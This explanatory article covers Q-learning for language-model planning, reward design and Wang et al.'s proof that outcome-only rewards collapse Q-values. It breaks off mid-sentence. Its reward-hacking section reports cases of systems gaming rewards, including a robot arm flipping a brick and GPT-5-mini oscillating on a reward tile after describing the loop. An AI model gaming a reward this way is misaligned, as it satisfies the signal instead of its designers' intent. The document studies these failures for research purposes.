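# Reward hacking in Q-learning for language-model planning, and how reward design prevents it

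## Q-learning, planning as path-finding, and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts value-based methods such as Q-learning with policy-based ones. Policy-based methods usually use the policy gradient, which raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed.

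Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. Q-learning is also possible, because a language model already computes a score for every word it might write next, and those scores can also serve as estimates of future reward. Someone has to design the reward for either method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang et al., 2026) examines how different rewards affect Q-learning when a language model has to plan by writing out a sequence of steps from a start to a goal. The models planned well with one plausible reward, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero with another.

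### States, actions and Q-values

A map with five places is enough to show the method. Four one-way roads join the places S, A, B, D and T:

```
S → A → B → T
↓
D
```

An agent starts at S and has to reach T. The only valid plan is S A B T. A road leads into D, but none leads out.

The *state* is the agent's current situation, here its location. An *action* is a move to another place. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. In this example, arriving at T earns 1 and every other move earns 0. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps counts as 0.81.

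The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The formula, as it appears in *QLASS* (2025), a method for guiding language agents with Q-values, is

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\right]$$

where π is the *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and r is the reward at each step. If the agent can only use the roads, the move B→T has a Q-value of 1, A→B has 0.9 and S→A has 0.81. S→D has 0, since nothing comes after it. An agent with these four numbers can do without the map: at S it compares 0.81 with 0 and goes to A.

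At the start of training the agent has only arbitrary numbers, often zeros. After each move it corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The target, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the highest discounted Q-value available in the new state. Computing that target and moving the estimate towards it is called a *Bellman backup*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

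Suppose the agent moves from A to B. Its current estimate for that move is 0.2, and it already has the correct value of 1 for B→T. The move earns a reward of 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With α = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A second pass over the same road raises it to 0.725, and further passes bring it closer to 0.9.

Because the target in this calculation is partly an estimate, the effect of the reward at T spreads back along the route to S, one road at a time. Errors spread the same way. If the agent had wrongly held a value of 1 for some move out of D, the update would have raised the value of S→D exactly as it raised that of A→B. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, in a finite problem, the estimates still converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. Those are the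 Q-values for the reward the designer supplied, whether or not that reward was a good one.

### Logits as Q-values

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the new state, so the transition involves no chance. Every text stops at an end marker or a length limit, so γ can be 1 and the total reward will still be finite. When the only reward is a score for the whole text, *ShiQ* assigns it to the last token and gives every earlier token 0.

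Before each token, the model computes a *logit* for every entry in its vocabulary, which is a score that can be any positive or negative number. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, giving higher logits higher probabilities. Q-learning for language models treats a token's logit as the Q-value of writing that token next. Training moves the logits towards their Bellman targets, so a model that always writes the token with the highest logit is choosing the token with the highest estimated future reward.

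Logits are an imperfect fit for Q-values because adding a constant to all the logits in a state doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100, but as Q-values they predict very different rewards. Ordinary training on text doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so we have no reason to expect a pretrained model's logits to be sensible estimates of reward at the start. Much of ShiQ's design deals with this mismatch.

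The other difficulty is the number of possible action sequences, which *QLASS* describes as growing very quickly with a large vocabulary. Even on the five-place map, three tokens from a vocabulary of five make 125 strings, and only one of them completes the plan from S.

### Planning as path-finding

Wang et al. made the problem tractable by shrinking the vocabulary to the nodes of a graph. A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them, like the places and roads above. The model receives a source and a target and writes a path, one node per token. For the map, the complete text is S T S A B T, which lists the source, the target, and then the path. Wang et al. connect this abstraction to practical systems, pointing to agents that must call software tools in an order that respects their dependencies, theorem provers that build on earlier theorems, and game-playing agents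 whose skills depend on one another.

A correct next node is adjacent to the current node and can reach the target. *Adjacency*, A[j,k], is 1 if an edge leads from node j to node k, and 0 otherwise. *Reachability*, R[i,k], is 1 if some chain of edges leads from node k to the target i, and a node counts as reaching itself. Wang et al. describe planning in this setting as a loop: list the correct next nodes, pick one at random, append it to the path, and repeat until the path reaches the target.

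At S, with T as the target, the five possible tokens compare as follows.

| Next token | Edge from S? | Can reach T? | What the step amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | the correct step |
| D | yes | no | legal, but a dead end |
| B | no | yes | an illegal jump over A |
| T | no | yes | an illegal jump straight to the goal |
| S | no | yes | an illegal repeat |

The table needs its last three rows because the model can write any node at any time. It computes a logit for each of the five nodes at every step, and nothing blocks an illegal move the way a wall would in a physical maze. If the model writes B after S, the text continues from B as if the edge existed. The path S B T therefore reaches the goal even though only its second step follows a real edge, and only checking its edges reveals the error. No legal step leaves D, so a model that reaches D can get to T only by an illegal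 one.

Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, fits the same scheme. The task is to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time. Wang et al. used four blocks and made each arrangement a node, with an edge wherever one valid move turns one arrangement into another. That gives 73 nodes: 24 with all the blocks in one stack, 24 with a stack of three and a loose block, 12 with two stacks of two, 12 with one stack of two and two loose blocks, and one with every block on the table. A plan is a path through these arrangements. An illegal token is an arrangement that no single move could produce from the current one, such as the whole stack turned upside down.

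Unlike the five-node map, Blocksworld has no dead end like D, so it can't test whether a model avoids one. Every move is reversible, which is why Wang et al. used an undirected graph, and any stack can be taken apart onto the table, so every arrangement can be reached from every other. A model can still go wrong by making an illegal move or by wandering.

### The training loss

Write i for the target, j for the current node and k for the node the model writes next, and let f(i,j)[k] be the logit for k. For each step of a path, Wang et al. train the model to reduce

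$$\ell=\Big(f(i,j)[k]-R-\big\{\max_{k'}f(i,k)[k']\big\}\Big)^2$$

The logit f(i,j)[k] is the model's current Q-value for writing k, and R is the reward for that step. The maximum is the highest logit in the next state, where k is the current node. If k is the target node, the path is over and Wang et al. set this term to 0. The reward and the maximum together form the Bellman target, and the loss is the squared difference between the Q-value and that target. Training treats the value in curly brackets as fixed. Otherwise, it could reduce the loss by moving the Bellman target towards the Q-value.

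No discount factor appears, which amounts to γ = 1. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces f(i,j)[k] by

$$(1-2\eta)\,f(i,j)[k]+2\eta\left(R+\max_{k'}f(i,k)[k']\right)$$

This is the Q-learning update with α = 2η. If η = 0.25, the Q-value of moving from A to B in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With the discount, it rose to 0.55.

A language model's state is the whole text, but f(i,j)[k] simplifies this substantially by depending only on the target and the current node. Wang et al. checked this simplification against small Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. One Transformer had a single layer and a single attention head (the component that draws information from earlier tokens). By the end of Q-learning, more than 95% of its attention was on the target, while a direct connection inside the network carried the current node forward.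 A two-layer version also attended mainly to the target and the current node.

The model needs only the target and the current node to choose a correct next step, but these don't record how it reached that node. The state after S A B is the same as after S B, with current node B and target T, so the logits are the same, even though one text is the start of a valid plan and the other has already broken the rules.

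### Outcome reward and process reward

The designer must choose the reward R, because the loss does not specify it. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines the two main kinds of reward for language models in general terms. An *outcome reward* depends on the finished text and is given only at the end. A *process reward* scores each step, and the total reward is the sum of these scores.

In Wang et al.'s version, the outcome reward is 1 at the step that writes the target, provided that every edge in the path exists, and 0 everywhere else. The three moves of S A B T earn 0, 0 and 1, while S B T and S D T earn nothing. A process reward could add a *legality penalty*, a fixed deduction for any step that doesn't follow an edge. With a penalty of 1, the jump from S to B would immediately lose the model 1 point, regardless of later steps. A rule can compute this penalty by looking up the edge.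 Where no rule exists, as for a step in a prose argument, a second model can learn to score the steps.

Outcome rewards suit tasks where quality can be judged only from the complete result, such as writing a correct program. Process rewards carry more information because they can credit the sound steps of an attempt that failed at the end, but they also require the designer to set more reward values, any of which could be wrong.

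### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes how AI systems "exploit misspecified objectives to achieve high reward without satisfying intended goals".

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, using a relative of Q-learning built for continuous movement. From the ordinary starting position, the arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the completed stack, because random movement hardly ever produces one. So they added rewards for intermediate steps. In one version, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for completing the stack.

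While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick raised that face. In another failure, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a weaker algorithm might never have found the flip, so better algorithms need more careful rewards.

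Language models show the same behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao placed GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a text version of a boat race in which arrow tiles along the circuit pay a reward. Without any training on the task, the model settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and it continued even after describing the oscillation in its written reasoning.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines reward hacking formally. It distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the agent receives. The pair is *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The paper gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning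 the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This standard for unhackability is demanding, and it covers any hacking that could happen, whether or not training would lead to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which hacking has occurred when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before that training.

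A hackable reward for the five-node map is easy to write by accident. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the text arrives at T, even if some steps don't follow edges. With γ = 0.9, the plan S A B T is worth 0.81 from the start, while the invalid jump S T is worth 1, so a model that learns its Q-values perfectly will choose the jump.

This trick doesn't work on the outcome reward in Wang et al., which is given only for valid paths. Q-learning still collapsed with this reward, and the models ended up earning almost none of it, so the reward had not been hacked by any of these definitions. Q-learning collapsed because the Q-values no longer separated good moves from bad ones. Wang et al. call this *Q-value bias*, and it can produce the same invalid plans as a reward for jumps.

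## Why rewarding only the finished plan fails

Wang et al. proved that Q-learning with an outcome reward can't converge to useful Q-values, even though the model earns nothing for an invalid plan. If training converges, then for any given goal, every move except the move to the goal itself has the same Q-value.

### The theorem

As before, f(i,j)[k] is the Q-value of writing node k when the target is i and the current node is j. A *stable point* is a set of Q-values that further training leaves unchanged on average, though single updates may still raise or lower them.

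Theorem 5.1 of Wang et al. uses the simplification that logits depend only on the target and the current node. It also assumes that a stable point exists and that exploration is persistent. *Persistent exploration* means that every combination of target, current node and next node, including those with illegal moves, makes up a positive fraction of the training steps in the long run.

Training meets the second assumption if the model sometimes writes a random node instead of the one it ranks highest. If it does so with probability ε and chooses evenly among n nodes, each node comes next with probability at least ε/n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this bound is one in a thousand, so for a given target, at least one path in a million begins with any particular pair of moves. The theorem requires only that this fraction be positive.

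Under these assumptions, each target i has a single number $c_i$ such that, at a stable point,

$$f(i,j)[k]=c_i\qquad\text{for every current node } j \text{ and every } k\neq i$$

A correct step, a step into a dead end and an illegal jump therefore all have the same Q-value, though that value can differ between targets. The theorem describes the solutions to which training can converge, but doesn't prove that training reaches them.

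### The proof, line by line

The proof starts from the training loss in the previous section, with the outcome reward $\mathbf{1}[\text{path valid}]\,\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ in the place of R. Each **1** equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the loss with respect to f(i,j)[k] is twice the difference between the Q-value and its Bellman target. At a stable point the average gradient is zero, which gives equation 4 of the paper:

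$$f(i,j)[k]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{path valid}]\,\mathbf{1}[k=i]\big]+\max_{k'}f(i,k)[k']$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the paths in which this move occurs. Persistent exploration matters because a move that never occurs in training has no gradient and so doesn't have to satisfy the equation.

The first case is a move to the target, k = i. This move ends the path, so the maximum is 0 by convention and only the average remains. That average, $q_j$, is the fraction of paths ending with a step from j to the target that are valid from beginning to end. If no edge leads from j to the target, $q_j$ is 0.

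For any other move, the reward is always 0 and the average drops out:

$$f(i,j)[k]=\max_{k'}f(i,k)[k']$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain j, so a move to k has the same Q-value from every node, whether or not an edge connects that node to k. The Q-values therefore lose the information about which steps are legal.

It remains to show that k doesn't matter either. Write v(k) for the right-hand side, the highest Q-value available at k. At k the model can write the goal, with Q-value $q_k$, or any other node k′, with Q-value v(k′). So

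$$v(k)=\max\Big(q_k,\ \max_{k'\neq i}v(k')\Big)$$

Let M be the largest v of any node other than the goal. Then v(k) is at least M, because M is one of the numbers in the outer maximum. It also can't exceed M, because M is the maximum over a set of nodes that includes k. Hence v(k) = M at every node, and M is the constant $c_i$. Wang et al. write this last step as one chain of equalities and drop the goal's term without explanation.

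The model can jump from any node to any other without penalty, so Q-learning treats the best future reward available anywhere on the graph as available from every node.

### How large the common value can be

The published proof ends once the Q-values are equal, but equation 4 has a further consequence that the paper does not state. Putting $c_i$ in place of every v in the last equation gives $c_i=\max(q_k,c_i)$. This holds whenever $c_i$ is at least as large as $q_k$, and it has to hold at every node. The equation sets no other limit, so the common value can be any number that satisfies

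$$c_i\ \geq\ \max_j q_j$$

If the best final step has a value of 0.5, then 0.5, 1 and 40 are all possible values of $c_i$, even though no path can earn more than 1. A Q-value of 40 for moving to A satisfies the equation as long as some move from A also has a Q-value of 40, some move from the next node does too, and so on indefinitely.

The goal therefore never has the strictly highest Q-value. Writing the goal has a Q-value of $q_j$, and every alternative has a Q-value of $c_i$, which is at least as high. The goal can tie for the highest Q-value at the node with the best final step. If $c_i$ is even slightly above the minimum, the tie disappears, and a model that always writes the token with the highest logit will never write the goal, even when the goal is one legal step away.

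The training loss does not reveal this problem. For every move except the last, the Q-value is $c_i$, the reward is 0, and the maximum Q-value for the next move is also $c_i$, so the loss is zero.

### The five-node map

On the map from the previous section (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D), only B has a road to T, so when T is the target, the final-step values at S, A and D are 0. The value at B is an average because the legal text S A B and the illegal text S B lead to the same state. If half of the paths that end with B→T have a legal history, the reward for that move is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, so its Q-value is 0.5. The common value c is then at least 0.5.

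The table compares these Q-values with the maximum reward the model could still earn after each move if its path has been legal so far.

| Move | Reward still obtainable | Q-value at a stable point |
|---|---|---|
| S→A, the correct step | 1 | c |
| S→D, into the dead end | 0 | c |
| S→B, an illegal jump | 0 | c |
| S→T, an illegal jump to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| A→B, the correct step | 1 | c |
| B→T, the correct last step | 1 | 0.5 |
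| B→A, an illegal step back | 0 | c |

At S, the Q-values don't favor A over D or B. The only remaining differences involve the goal token, which has a Q-value of 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere. The Q-values therefore still show which node has a road to the goal, but the model can't use this information because other moves always score at least as well.

Suppose training starts with every Q-value at zero. At first only B→T changes, rising towards 0.5. The Bellman backup then raises every move into B, including the illegal jumps from S and D as well as the legal step from A. Once the jump from D to B has a Q-value of 0.5, D no longer looks like a dead end, and the next backup raises S→D to 0.5 as well. S→A and S→D then both have an estimated value of 0.5, although their true values are 1 and 0.

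If c is exactly 0.5 and the model breaks ties at random, it picks A at S with probability 1/4, B at A with probability 1/4, and T at B with probability 1/5. It therefore writes the valid plan once in 80 attempts on average, and never writes it if c is higher than 0.5.

### What sets the common value

The same ambiguity arises in a problem with just one decision. Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, considers an agent that can either stay where it is or move to a terminal state. Bertsekas uses costs. In terms of rewards, suppose that staying earns 0 and finishing earns some positive amount r. Without a discount, the best total reward V must satisfy V = max(r, V), which is true of every V from r upwards. The true answer is r, since an agent that stays forever earns nothing. Repeated Bellman backups find this answer if the starting estimate is r or less, but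 they leave a higher estimate unchanged.

Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that such an error can change the agent's choice. They study planning under rules written in a formal logic, such as a rule that a robot must keep returning to some location. In their example, one action leads to a state with a value of 1, and the other leads to a state where the agent loops forever without reward. Without discounting, the equation for the looping state only requires its value to equal itself, so a value of 2 is a solution and makes the worthless action look better. They prove that, for their kind of reward and a given policy, the equation has a unique, correct solution only if the unrewarded states have a discount factor below 1 or the values in such loops are fixed at zero.

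Path-finding has a loop of this kind at every node, because the model can write the current node again. This move is illegal, but the outcome reward doesn't penalize it. When the model is at B, the Bellman target for writing B again is the highest Q-value of any move from B. Writing B is one of those moves, so the target can't be lower than the Q-value of writing B. So if each logit changes independently and the step size is small enough not to overshoot, no update can lower that Q-value.

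A high starting value is therefore permanent. If the logit for repeating B is 3 at the start of Q-learning, training will raise the logit for every move into B to at least 3. Wang et al. started from a model already trained to imitate example paths, and that imitation training doesn't keep the logits below the highest reward a path can earn.

Chance can raise the common value too. Let all the Q-values at B be 0.5, and let each update move an estimate halfway to its target. Two valid paths in a row raise the Q-value of B→T to 0.875. If the model then repeats B, the Q-value of that move rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. A few invalid paths will lower B→T again but can't lower the repeat, so the goal no longer ties for the highest Q-value at B, even though training started from the lowest value that the equation allows.

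These last two effects follow from the update rule for a table of separate logits. In a Transformer, an update to one logit also shifts others through the shared weights, so the logit for the repeat could fall in practice.

### The collapse in the experiment

Wang et al. tested the outcome reward on a random graph of 100 nodes, with a probability of 0.15 for each possible edge. They used about 20% of the source–target pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. They first trained a one-layer Transformer on example paths for the training pairs to produce a base model. Every reinforcement-learning run started from this base model, which wrote its own paths and received rewards for them. To measure accuracy, they had each model write the highest-logit node at every step and checked whether the resulting path was valid.

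With the outcome reward, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero on both the training pairs and the test pairs. When the reward also penalised illegal steps, Q-learning matched policy gradient on the training pairs and beat it on the test pairs.

The low accuracy on training pairs is more informative than the low accuracy on test pairs, which alone could have been a failure to generalise from a fifth of the pairs. The base model could already plan for the training pairs, so Q-learning destroyed an ability that the model had at the start. We would expect this from the theorem. When every node except the goal has the same logit, the model chooses among them arbitrarily, and on a graph this sparse such a choice is usually an illegal move.

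The collapse requires both the outcome reward and the Bellman backup. Policy gradient can also use a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, and in the runs without a penalty for moving away from the base model, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there. With that reward, its loss includes terms only from valid paths, and no estimate passes from one move to the one before it, so an illegal jump to B can't gain credit from the valid paths that go through B.

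Near-zero accuracy is better evidence that the model failed than of why it failed. Wang et al. plotted the logits of a model trained with the step penalty, in which the correct moves came to have the highest logits, but they give no such plot for the collapsed model. Its logits may have become equal, as the theorem requires at a stable point, or they may have kept drifting without reaching one, which would reduce accuracy just as much.

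### Reward hacking or Q-value bias?

The September 2025 version of the paper called this failure reward hacking. The March 2026 abstract instead calls it Q-value bias and says that careful reward design is needed to prevent it. The abstract on the ICLR conference site has the same wording.

There is a reasonable case for the older name, reward hacking. The designer chose a reward, the model trained on it and produced invalid plans, and a different reward fixed the problem, which is how reward hacking usually looks to a designer. The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also applies the term to cases where the reward itself is sensible. It distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, where an agent gets around the task through a bug or an omission. Path-finding has such an omission, because nothing stops the model from writing a node it can't legally reach. The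 collapsed Q-values are as high for these jumps as for legal steps.

However, even in this broad sense, a hack has to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", and an illegal jump obtains none. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual pattern as good performance on the proxy reward and poor performance on the true one, but the collapsed model does badly on both. If the designer wants a valid plan, the proxy and true rewards are identical here, so a policy can't gain on one while losing on the other. That makes the outcome reward unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

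The collapse does not meet the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, although that definition comes closest. Under it, a reward is hackable only if an optimal policy for that reward earns less true reward than the base model. The collapsed model does earn less, but it is not an optimal policy for the outcome reward. An optimal policy would write only valid plans, and Q-learning did not find one.

*Goal misgeneralisation* doesn't fit either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the term for agents that pursue goals that conflict with those in their training objective, but a model that assigns nearly every move the same Q-value isn't pursuing a different goal.

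Q-value bias is therefore the more accurate name. Someone who hears "reward hacking" will probably look for invalid plans that earn the reward. They would find none for this outcome reward and could conclude that it is safe to use. The name "Q-value bias" directs them to the learned estimates, where the fault appears as equal values for S→A and S→D.

The newer name is imperfect because "bias" suggests estimates that are all too high or all too low. An equal error in every Q-value at a node would be harmless because the best move would still rank first. The collapse is harmful because it removes the differences between the moves' values, even if the shared value is correct for one of them.

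## Conditions under which the failure occurs

The collapse depends on the outcome reward and on four features of how Wang et al. set up Q-learning: the Q-values do not depend on how the model reached the current node, there is no penalty for delay, the model can write illegal tokens, and each Bellman target uses the highest Q-value in the next state. The table shows the Q-values at S on the five-node map, with T as the target, when only one of these features changes. Where legal and illegal texts still share a state, B→T has a value of 0.5, as before.

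| Change | S→A, the correct step | S→B, an illegal jump | S→D, the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | c | c |
| State is the whole text, with a length limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount of γ = 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Illegal tokens blocked | 1 | never written | 0 |
| Average over next moves instead of the maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Observed outcomes instead of estimates | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

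These entries are calculations based on equation 4 of the paper, not measurements.

### Forgetting an illegal step

The texts S A B and S B share one set of Q-values, so the value that B→T gains after the legal text S A B also raises the value of the illegal jump from S to B.

The attention measurements give only limited support for this simplification, Assumption 3.1 in Wang et al. The figure of more than 95% of attention on the target comes from a run whose process reward checks only the current step, so remembering earlier steps could not increase the reward. The figure is also an average over example paths that are all valid, so it doesn't show where the model attends after an illegal step.

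A one-layer model would have difficulty tracking legality, since it would have to compare neighbouring tokens earlier in the text. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a two-layer Transformer that finds paths by depth-first search, and its first layer only copies information from each token to the next. Full-size language models have many layers and may well detect an earlier illegal step. If they do, Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply to them as it stands.

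Suppose, then, that the state is the whole text h, and that every text ends at T or after a fixed number of moves. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines Q-values on full histories with a fixed final step in this way. The condition for a stable point becomes

$$Q(h,k)=R(h,k)+\max_{k'}Q(hk,k')$$

where hk is the text after adding k, and the maximum is 0 if that text is complete. Each Q-value now depends only on the Q-values of longer texts, so we can work backwards from the longest ones.

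If the limit is three moves after the first S, the third move ends the text, so its Q-value is just its reward. That reward is 1 for writing T after S A B and 0 in every other case. One move earlier, writing B after S A has a value of 1 because the best next move has a value of 1. After S B, every continuation has a value of 0 because the text already contains an illegal step. Therefore, at S, A has a value of 1, while B and D have values of 0.

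The same argument works for any graph and any length limit. The Q-value is 1 if the text is legal, the next step is legal, and the model can still reach the target in the remaining moves, and 0 otherwise. Repeating B can no longer preserve a wrong value, because S A B and S A B B are different states. Wang et al. also stop texts at a maximum length, but f(i,j)[k] doesn't record how many moves remain, so their limit doesn't have this effect.

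When each state is a whole text, there are too many states to visit in training, so the network has to generalise. With 100 nodes, for example, there are ten billion possible sequences of five moves. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) instead propose keeping only the part of the history that affects the reward. A *reward machine* is a small set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. In one of their examples, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The robot's location alone doesn't determine its reward, but its location and the machine's state together do, so Q-learning can store one Q-value for each combination of location, machine state and action.

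For path-finding, the machine needs a single flag that records whether every step so far has followed an edge. The texts S A B and S B then lead to different states, and no reward can follow S B. This is enough to give S→B its correct value of 0 if the Q-values start at zero. It may not be enough otherwise, because without a discount the Q-values in the "broken" states only have to equal one another, so a high starting value can remain there. The machine in the coffee example avoids this problem by ending the episode without reward as soon as the robot breaks a decoration.

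Toro Icarte and colleagues also use each move to update the Q-values for every state of the machine, including those the agent wasn't in. The text S B T earns nothing, but under the machine's rules B→T would have earned 1 after a legal start, so the model can learn from that step too. This would suit path-finding, where a weak model writes many broken paths that contain legal steps. The method requires someone to supply the rules. Later methods learn them from data, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes earlier attempts to do this as fragile when rewards are noisy.

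### No cost for delay

Stochastic shortest-path theory studies agents that must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) distinguishes *proper* policies, which have a positive chance of reaching the goal from every state within a fixed number of steps, from *improper* policies, which do not. The standard theorem, stated in *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. Under these conditions, the Bellman equation has a single solution, and an agent that always takes the best action under that solution acts optimally.

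Path-finding with an outcome reward does not meet the second condition. A model that writes B forever never reaches the goal, but it also never receives a penalty. Francis-Staite calls such a loop a zero-cycle and describes the usual fix of adding a small penalty to every unpenalized step.

On the five-node map, this repair gives a unique solution that ranks the moves incorrectly. If each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, B→T is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and any move into B is worth 0.3, whether or not a road leads there. S→A is worth 0.2 because it needs one more step, and S→D is also worth 0.2 because the model can jump from D to B. The best move at S is now the illegal jump to B.

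Discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.9, B→T keeps its value of 0.5 and every move into B is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. S→A and S→D are each worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. For any γ between 0 and 1, if the best final step is worth q, jumping straight to its node is worth γq, while a legal route through one other node is worth only γ²q. As the model takes the jump more often, fewer of its paths through B are valid and q falls, but the jump is still worth more as long as q is positive. Without a discount, the correct step can at least tie with the jump.

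A discount removes inflated starting values. If the Q-value for repeating B starts at 3 and γ = 0.9, its first Bellman target is 2.7. Later targets are lower, and the value eventually settles at 0.45.

Once the state records legality, a discount also becomes useful for ranking. On the map, S→A is then worth 0.81 and S→B is worth 0. On graphs with several valid routes, the discount favours the shorter ones. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an agent searching a tree for a hidden goal. Without a discount, every policy that always finds the goal has the same expected reward. When some branches are more likely than others to hold the goal and the discount factor is close enough to 1, only the policy that searches the most likely branches first maximises expected reward. That policy also has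 the shortest expected search.

Combining a discount with step costs is riskier. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move forward from position x costs x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 15 in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 per move forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, staying costs 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so an agent that minimises discounted cost stays at 0. A discounted outcome reward without step costs doesn't have this problem, because a valid plan earns more than endless wandering, which earns nothing.

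### Freedom to write illegal tokens

A designer who knows which edges exist can *mask* illegal tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, so that the model never writes them. Every text is then legal, so it no longer matters that the Q-values ignore the history. B→T always earns 1, so A→B and S→A also have a value of 1. D has no legal next token, so the text ends there without reward and S→D has a value of 0.

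The mask also has to cover the maximum in the Bellman target. Training never updates the logit of a token the model can't write, but an unmasked maximum would still include it. If the base model had a logit of 3 for some illegal move out of D, the value of S→D would rise to 3 and exceed the value of the correct step.

Even a complete mask can leave errors on a graph with loops. For example, the map could also have a place E, with roads from D to E and back. Neither road leads to T, but if D→E and E→D both start with a value of 2, they keep that value when there is no discount, and S→D again looks better than S→A.

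Blocksworld has no such trap, but masking still leaves its Q-values uninformative. Any two arrangements that the model can turn into each other without passing through the goal must have the same value, which is at least 1. A move towards the goal therefore has no higher Q-value than a move away from it, and the model can move the same two blocks back and forth until it runs out of tokens. If the shared value is exactly 1, it is correct, because a detour doesn't reduce the return without a discount. Adding a discount solves both problems, because the values in the loop between D and E fall to 0 and the highest Q-value in Blocksworld belongs to a move on a shortest plan.

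With a mask and a discount, the outcome reward is enough for Q-learning to rank moves correctly. But the model learns nothing about illegal tokens, so it can produce them again if it is used without the mask. Ending the text without reward at the first illegal token avoids this. No reward can follow such a move, so its Q-value is exactly 0. The designer then needs the list of edges only during training. Yang and colleagues use this rule in their tree search.

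### Learning from estimates

The maximum in the Bellman target gives every node the same value, but illegal jumps could still score well without it. If the target instead used the average Q-value of the model's next move, and the model wrote all five tokens equally often, a move into B would have a Q-value of 0.2 and a move to S, A or D would have one of 0.1. The nodes would then have different values, but the illegal jump S→B would score twice as much as the correct step S→A, because the target for a move into B estimates B's value regardless of how the model got there.

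Observed outcomes don't have this flaw. No text that contains S→B or S→D is valid, so the average reward after either move is 0, while texts that contain S→A sometimes earn 1. Forgetting the history also does little harm here, because the model chooses its next node from the target and the current node alone. If the length limit rarely cuts a text short, earlier illegal steps reduce the average reward of every next move by the same proportion, so the ranking of the moves doesn't change.

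Policy gradient learns from observed outcomes. By Theorem 4.1 of Wang et al., its loss with the outcome reward is the same as the loss for imitating only the valid paths that the model has just written. For a given target and current node, the gradient of that loss with respect to the logit of node k is

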